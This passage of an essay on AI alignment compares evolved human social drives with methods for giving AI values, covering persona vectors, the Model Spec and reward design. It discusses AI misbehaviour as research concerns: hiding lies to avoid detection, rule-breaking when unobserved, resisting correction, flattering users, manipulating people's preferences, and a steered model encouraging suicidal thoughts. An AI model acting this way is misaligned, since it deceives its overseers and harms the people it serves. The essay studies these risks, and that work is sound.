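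A bigger gap is that approval is not the same as rank. The circuit could make you want your colleagues to think well of you, but it gives you no direct reason to want them to think less of somebody else. Yet people often compare themselves with others, and may envy a friend who wins an award. Byrnes now thinks envy isn't a social instinct, and compares it to seeing someone with a juice box when you want juice and can't have any. That could explain why you want an award your friend won, but much of the appeal of an award is that few people get one. So the circuit is a fairly good explanation of the wish to be admired, but a less complete one of the wish to be admired more than others.

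### Did evolution make status itself a goal?

Eli Tyre, who writes about AI safety, thinks the wish for status shows that evolution can give people an abstract goal. In his essay *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, he responds to a common argument about evolution and AI. Natural selection favours genes that leave many copies of themselves, but people don't aim to spread their genes, and many use contraception. The argument is that evolution could only give people simple desires close to the senses, such as a taste for sugar, and that those desires stopped serving reproduction when the world changed.

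Tyre thinks status is different. What counts as high status varies enormously between cultures, yet people nearly everywhere learn to recognise and pursue it. They may spend decades on careers that did not exist when the human brain evolved, and they want a good reputation on internet forums where they never see anyone's face. He contrasts this with male sexual desire, which responds to signs of health and fertility. Heterosexual men don't stop finding a woman attractive when they learn she is infertile, which suggests their desire is tied to those signs and not to fertility itself.

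After many readers objected, Tyre called his original post "badly written" and narrowed his claim. He now argued only that evolution had connected an abstract, learned idea to human planning, which he had previously heard was impossible. He no longer presented status as a success for evolution, which had not produced people who aim to spread their genes.

Tyre himself raised the first difficulty, that he might be defining status after the fact to fit what people seek. If "status" just means whatever people turned out to seek from one another, it is no surprise that they seek it. One reader pointed out that grooming is a mark of status in some primates, but learning this doesn't make anyone want to be groomed. People do want the human kind of status, but we formed our idea of it by watching what they pursue.

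The objection is fair, but some of what Tyre wanted to explain is a real pattern, even if "status" is a loose name for it. Another reader complained that status-seeking can explain any choice after the fact, whether a man spends the evening with friends or stays late at work. Someone answered that most things a person could do would not raise their status at all, so it is still informative that people so often choose the few that would.

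A second reply is that several motives may produce the pattern. One reader accepted that people plan for years to gain respect, but doubted that all their efforts serve a single purpose, or that anyone had defined status precisely enough to check. Byrnes gives the example of Bob, who wants to sit with the popular children at lunch and at dinner dreams of becoming a film star. An observer would say that Bob wants status both times, but Bob might never have noticed that the two wishes have anything in common.

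Tyre replied that people move towards prestige so consistently, in such varied forms, that they probably have some concept of it, even if they can't put it into words. Byrnes's theory explains the consistency without such a concept. In both daydreams, Bob imagines people who matter to him being pleased with him. The same inborn circuit makes both futures attractive, so Bob's world model doesn't need a concept that connects them.

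If Byrnes is right, people should sometimes enjoy approval that doesn't raise their status. He suggests that people might one day become addicted to flattering digital friends, whose praise would feel good without raising anyone's standing. Genes would have given people a reward that usually leads them towards status, but not a desire for status itself. That is less than Tyre described, though the reward would still respond to much more than smiles and other things the senses can detect.

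The method may also work for very few ideas. It depends on the overlap between "I am happy" and "you are happy", which lets a predictor that learned from one respond to the other. Reproductive fitness has no such overlap with anything a person feels. Experience also could not easily correct a mistaken forecast of fitness, because people usually die before they could count their descendants, and the count would come too late to be useful anyway.

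## What follows for giving AI human-like values?

Turner compared genes to programmers who have to write an AI system's reward code before the system has learned the concept they want it to value. But unlike evolution, programmers can train a system first, look for the concept inside it, and then change how the system uses it. If the system is a language model, which learns by predicting enormous amounts of text, they can also write down what they want it to value, because it has already learned what the words mean.

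### Finding a trait inside a language model

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers of calculation. Researchers have found that a character trait such as altruism often corresponds to a direction, a particular pattern of increases and decreases in these numbers. They call this direction a persona vector.

*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) describes how to find one for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, a small model with 28 layers. The researchers collected pairs of answers to the same questions, one meant to be altruistic and the other not. A second language model rated every answer from 0 to 100 for altruism, and the researchers kept only the pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the other scored less. They then averaged the differences in activations:

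x = (1/n) Σ (Pᵢ − Nᵢ)

Here Pᵢ is the model's average activations during the altruistic answer in pair i, Nᵢ is the average for the other answer, and n is the number of pairs. The researchers calculated a vector for every layer but mostly used the one for layer 20, which had stable effects.

Suppose a layer had only two numbers, which averaged (3, 1) during altruistic answers and (1, 2) during the others. The persona vector would be (2, −1). To measure altruism in new activations, a researcher multiplies them by the vector and adds up the results:

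3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5 for a typical altruistic answer, and 1 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0 for a typical answer of the other kind

To make the model more altruistic, the researcher adds the vector to the model's activations as it generates text, which would change activations of (1, 2) to (3, 1).

This is very close to the search by example that one of Turner's readers thought genes might use. Developers can run such a search on any model whose activations they can record.

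### A map of characters

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used a similar method to compare 275 characters, from editors and jesters to ghosts, in three models made by different companies. Each model answered 240 questions under each of five sets of instructions for playing a character, for a total of 1,200 answers per character. They also recorded how the models answered when playing no character.

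In all three models, characters differed mainly in how much they resembled the helpful assistant that companies train models to be. Consultants and reviewers were at the assistant-like end of this axis, and bards and ghosts at the other. The models' usual persona was 3 per cent of the axis's length from the most assistant-like character. The characters' positions on the axis correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models.

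This similarity is in how the characters relate to one another, not in where a model represents them, so it isn't the regularity that Sutskever needed for his guess about coordinates. A developer still has to find the axis separately in each model after training. The similarity was also weaker for smaller differences between the characters. The third most important axis in Qwen had a correlation of 0.56 with the third in Llama, and the third in Gemma was nearly unrelated to either.

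Lu and colleagues also changed the models' behaviour by pushing activations away from the assistant end. The models then more readily claimed to be someone else, and strong pushes often made them sound mystical or theatrical. Models sometimes drifted in the same direction without being pushed. Coding and practical questions kept them in their usual persona, but emotional conversations and requests to reflect on their own workings tended to move them away from it.

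In one test, Llama talked with a simulated user in distress, drifted steadily away from the assistant persona and ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts. Keeping its activations within their normal range along the axis lessened the problem. The same technique made harmful or bizarre answers less common without reducing the models' abilities. The researchers concluded that training moves a model towards the assistant persona but "only loosely tethers" it there.

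### How much of Turner's comparison is left?

These results considerably weaken the comparison for systems that people can inspect after training. Turner was right that programmers can't know in advance where a concept will be, but they can now look for it after training. Genes can't do the same, because they can't respond to what a particular child has learned.

But finding a concept is easier than making a system act on it. According to *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026), Frising and Balcells found that directions for personality traits worked well for measuring the traits but less well for changing them. Another team found that the directions for the five main personality traits overlap, so strengthening one may alter another. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) reports that steering varies in effect from prompt to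 prompt and can overshoot, and that researchers have begun to adjust its strength as the model writes. *Persona Dosing* (2026), which aims to control traits by degrees, warns that trait scores "are not safety guarantees".

A persona vector also depends on how its examples were judged. GPT-4.1-mini rated the answers for the altruism vector, so the vector captures what that model scored as altruistic. If an answer can look altruistic without being so, the vector may partly represent the appearance of altruism. More examples wouldn't fix this if the model misjudged them all in the same way.

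### Values written in words

OpenAI publishes a long document called the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as its "formal framework for model behavior". On 29 October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values. In OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it explained that models increasingly need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises what the values mean:

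| Value | What OpenAI asks of a model |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness to human intent | Understand what matters to people and help them pursue it |
| Harm minimisation | Respect firm safety limits and consider foreseeable consequences |
| Honesty and transparency | Be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is unsure of |
| Human agency | Strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves |
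| Care | Consider the people affected, follow relevant norms and do reliable work |

Genes could not contain an instruction like "respect human agency." Human agency has no smell or shape, and a brain can represent it only after years of learning. A language model has already learned the concept from text by the time its developers give it this instruction, so they can refer to the concept by name.

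But a model can understand a value without acting on it, just as a robot could understand Rita's insult and not react. Developers have to connect the words to behaviour, and they do much of this through training. In one common method, a second language model grades the first model's answers against the written principles, and the grades serve as rewards. Even so, the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), relays a Reuters report that OpenAI's current models do not yet fully reflect the updated Model Spec and that the company is exploring other training methods.

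Even the choice of words is disputed. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, compared the old and new versions line by line. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about hard cases. He also regrets that OpenAI removed "love humanity", "kindness" and "be curious" when it cut what it called style guidance, because he doesn't consider loving humanity a style. He contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, which emphasizes character and virtue more.

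His complaint matters here because evolution apparently shaped motives. According to Byrnes, genes contain no rules of conduct, and people follow rules largely because they care what others feel and think. OpenAI mostly describes the conduct it wants and relies on training to produce whatever motive will sustain that conduct.

### Writing a reward function instead

Byrnes wants researchers to prepare for AI that learns more like a brain. He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, to build a world model, plan with it and keep learning from rewards. Its code would include a reward function, the rule that calculates the reward r, and its programmers could make that rule anything they liked.

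In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes points out that a tiny change to this rule can completely change what a system learns. A program that gets +1 for winning a board game and −1 for losing will become an excellent player. If the programmers swap the two numbers, it will become extremely good at losing. Byrnes complains that a 300-page textbook on learning from reward typically spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to get more of it.

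Writing a good reward function is hard even when the goal is clear. Byrnes compares a penalty for lying, which sounds sensible, with a penalty for getting caught lying, which sounds dangerous. In practice they are the same, because the code can only penalize lies that somebody detects. A system trained with this penalty may become honest, or it may learn to hide its lies better.

His alternative is to borrow from human social drives. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he describes three things that programmers would need to supply:

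1. **Labelled concepts of feelings.** The reward function has to recognise when the system is thinking that someone is pleased or upset. The system could have feelings of its own and learn from them, as people do in Byrnes's theory. Or it could watch many hours of video of people, after which programmers would search its network for the concepts it had formed. Byrnes leans towards the search. He doubts that programmers could write the concepts by hand, because most of the work lies in how a concept relates to everything else the system knows.
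2. **Attention to people.** The system has to use these concepts when it notices or thinks about someone. Ordinary software can already detect faces and speech, so it could do the job of the brain's inborn detectors. Paying attention to people should probably be slightly rewarding in itself.
3. **Rewards that depend on those thoughts.** Watching videos could teach the system to enjoy other people's happiness, but only live conversation could teach it to enjoy their approval, because the people in a video aren't reacting to it.

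Byrnes would leave out the parts of the human circuit that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or want to pick fights. Programmers could also decide whose approval the AI cares about, which he notes parents can't do with a teenager.

The search for concepts runs into a version of Turner's problem again, because this kind of AI would never stop learning. Suppose programmers label the concept "this person is pleased" and reward the system whenever the concept is active. If they keep updating the label from new examples, the system may eventually find situations, perhaps involving new technology, in which the examples no longer match what the programmers meant. If they stop updating it, the system's understanding will keep changing until the old label refers to something else. Byrnes finds both outcomes unacceptable and has no solution.

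In Asterisk, Marblestone divides machine learning into architectures, learning rules and training signals. He thinks AI researchers have largely mastered the first two but neglected training signals, where evolution may have done some of its most useful work. He therefore suggests comparing the reward circuits of related species with different social instincts, to learn how those circuits train the rest of the brain.

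He also mentions that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton became more hopeful about AI when he considered that a mother's instincts let a baby strongly influence someone far more intelligent and powerful. Marblestone calls the idea "wacky-sounding" but thinks Byrnes's framework could turn it into a research programme.

### Does this matter if AI stays built on language models?

Marblestone concedes that if large language models are enough for general intelligence, Byrnes's model of the brain "doesn't have much to tell us about AI safety". Language models get their concepts from text, and people can tell them in words what to value.

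Byrnes thinks language models will not be enough. One of his examples is driving, which a person can learn in about a week with very little instruction, while driverless cars have taken dozens of experts about 15 years and billions of dollars. A reader replied that the person already has years of experience of the world, and that engineers have spent a century designing roads and cars for human drivers. This objection makes the comparison much less impressive. According to The Decoder (2025), Sutskever clarified after his interview with Patel that making current systems larger would continue to improve them, but that "something important" would still be missing.

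Since then, AI companies have given their language models more and more to do. In October 2026, OpenAI wrote about models that "take more consequential actions in the world". Each year that language models keep advancing makes Byrnes's forecast look less likely, though it doesn't refute it.

The choice of rewards matters for language models too. Developers train them with rewards after they have learned from text, and one of Byrnes's readers argued that this stage largely determines which of their learned behaviours appear. A grader that sees only a model's answers can't punish a lie it doesn't detect, however carefully the principle against lying is written. So Byrnes's warning about "getting caught" applies to today's systems, even if his proposed circuit never does.

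### The case for an AI that wants approval

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes argues that Approval Reward explains why people find it natural to be helpful and accept correction. He quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who observed that if we were trying to help some creatures and they strongly disliked our way of helping, most of us would try something else. An AI that wanted only to achieve a result would have no such reason to stop, and it would have a reason to resist correction, because correction might make it no longer pursue that result.

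People, by contrast, are often glad to let their values change. Byrnes thinks this is because we mostly want to have whatever desires our friends and heroes would admire, and they tend to admire people who can learn. Approval also helps people carry out long plans. Someone saving for a car gives up small pleasures for months, but from the first day can enjoy telling friends about the plan or imagining their reaction.

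Byrnes thinks the most important feature of Approval Reward is that it responds to thoughts as well as events. He imagines secretly pressing a reward button whenever a robot follows a rule. The robot would learn to want somebody to notice it following rules, and it might break them when alone. A person, by contrast, feels bad as soon as they imagine how a friend would react to a lie, even if the friend would never find out. The human reward system can, in effect, detect what the person is thinking. Developers who can find concepts inside a neural network might be able to build something similar.

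Byrnes also wants an AI's desire for approval to restrain its sympathy. An extremely capable AI that cared only about making people feel good might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. A desire for approval should discourage it from doing this, because people would be horrified. In Byrnes's view, that desire would also lead the AI to follow social norms and respect what people want for themselves.

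He distinguishes three possibilities for future AI. A language model may already show some of the effects of Approval Reward, because it learns from text by people who have it. An AI that learns mainly from rewards would have nothing like it unless programmers put it there. And he thinks the standard theory of an ideally rational agent can't accommodate Approval Reward, at least not in a way that would produce the human effects. He takes no position on whether language models would keep seeking approval as they become more powerful.

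### Flattery and concealment

People who want approval also sugar-coat bad news, hide their mistakes and let others take the blame. An AI that wanted approval could do all of this.

OpenAI produced a mild version by accident. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI later explained that, among other changes, it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

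A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for popularity with users, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If popularity makes up a share w of the reward, the two answers earn the same when

0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w

which gives w = 1/3. Below that share, training favours the candid answer, and above it, the flattering one. The users don't have to want flattery. They only have to rate it slightly too highly, and the developers only have to give their ratings slightly too much weight.

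Later in 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues measured the problem in 11 leading models, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. The models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. In experiments with about 1,600 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. So users' approval can reward a model for advice that makes their relationships worse.

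OpenAI's new Model Spec addresses this with written guidance. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's warning that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people where they most need its abilities. But OpenAI also doesn't want a model to decide privately what someone "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that they may regret it, but it should leave the decision to them.

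Byrnes agrees that immediate approval is a bad target, and he thinks eventual approval could be even worse. An AI that wanted people to be pleased with it in the long run might try to change what pleases them. If it were powerful enough, it could turn people into adoring fans and then alter their brains so they could adore it more. A model that flatters people is a small problem by comparison, because people can notice the flattery and withdraw the model.

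### Can pride survive without an audience?

Byrnes spends much of his *Notes* debating whether people are honest only because they might get caught. When he is tempted to say something untrue, he imagines being caught and feels ashamed. An AI far more capable than the people around it might come to see getting caught as impossible, and could then stop being honest.

He replies first that he dislikes lying even when the other person wouldn't mind, and that he will happily annoy people by disagreeing if he is sure he is right. This makes him think he cares more about being an honest person than about his reputation. Second, he points out that people can try to live up to a fictional hero. They don't try to brainwash the hero into liking them, so a desire for imagined approval need not lead to manipulation.

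The replies show that people have such motives, but not that the motives would last in an AI. Byrnes acknowledges that people often behave badly when they have unchecked power or no social contact, which suggests that pride needs occasional support from real approval and disapproval. He thinks motives could withstand an extreme imbalance of power, but that this is "not automatic".

He therefore looks at how people come to be proud of particular things. Bob might become a proud wine expert because people he admires love wine. Or he might love the taste first, come to admire others who share his enthusiasm, and then want to be the kind of person they would admire. Byrnes doubts that the first route would work for AI. If an AI wanted the approval of a man called Hugh, the things that earned it would all have Hugh's approval in common, but only some of them would be honest. Seeming honest is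 also easier to learn than being honest, because Hugh's immediate reaction depends on how honest the AI seems.

Byrnes prefers the second route. He would give an AI a strong dislike of being confused and a delight in understanding things, and hope it became proud of finding the truth and sharing it, even when people didn't want to hear it. He calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". He admits that the plan resembles his own temperament, its central mechanism is unclear, and it looks absurdly convoluted. "I hate it and expect it to fail," he writes, though he thinks the other plans he knows of are worse.

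### Sutskever's hope for sentient life

Sutskever, by contrast, said in the interview with Patel that companies should build AI that is "robustly aligned to care about sentient life specifically", meaning anything that can feel. He thought this might be easier than making AI care about humans alone, because the AI would itself be sentient. His evidence was that people have some empathy for animals, which he also attributed to shared circuits in the brain. If the first few very powerful systems cared in this way, he thought things could go well for quite some time.

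Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs. There might be trillions of them, so an AI that cared equally about all sentient life would give humans very little weight. Sutskever accepted that his criterion might not be the best one, but he wanted it on a short list of ideas for companies to consider. He said it would also help to cap the power of the strongest systems, though he didn't know how. He warned that people might not like the results if a very powerful system single-mindedly pursued even a sensible goal.

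The argument from shared circuits may strengthen Patel's objection. Millidge expected this sort of empathy to be strongest towards those most like us, so an AI that learned about feelings from its own case might care more about other AIs than about humans. By Byrnes's argument about tofu and feta, an AI that can tell its own pain from someone else's may also learn not to react to the other person's. People's treatment of animals isn't very reassuring either, since we feel for a dog in pain, yet most of us eat animals. Sutskever himself allowed that human empathy for them might not be "big enough".

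Byrnes would aim the AI's concern at people, and animals would benefit because most people want to treat them well. That would give human wishes more protection, but it would make the welfare of animals, and of any sentient AIs, depend on how much humans care about them. The two proposals differ over who deserves concern, and brain research can't settle that.

### What a designer can take from the brain

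If Byrnes is roughly right, AI designers could copy the brain's method for attaching a value to a concept they can't locate in advance. They would choose a simple signal, train a predictor to forecast it from the AI's own concepts, and use the forecast to calculate rewards. The hand-recognition program showed that the training step can work in software, at least for recognising things.

The values this method produces depend partly on the signal and partly on the learner's experience. A poorly chosen signal can teach the wrong thing or be satisfied in an unintended way, as when Dulac's mice got touch from a cloth-lined tunnel. With different experiences, Byrnes's circuit could make one person compassionate and another ambitious. If evolution used this method, it still didn't give people the goal of spreading their genes.

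Children also have much that an AI would lack, including human bodies, a slow childhood and years among people who can stop them from doing harm. Byrnes argues that if humans are capable of bringing about a good future, sufficiently human-like AI probably is too. This suggests that the approach could succeed, but a designer would also need to know how often it does. Many people with normal social instincts have done terrible things once they had power.

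Researchers could begin to test the approach on simple artificial agents that work for simulated observers. They could reward some agents whenever an observer approved of what they did, and others according to the agent's own forecast of what the observer would feel if he knew everything. Both groups would then get a chance to hide a mistake that no observer could see. If Byrnes is right, the second group should admit the mistake more often. The researchers could then gradually make the agents more capable than the observers and see whether the difference lasts.
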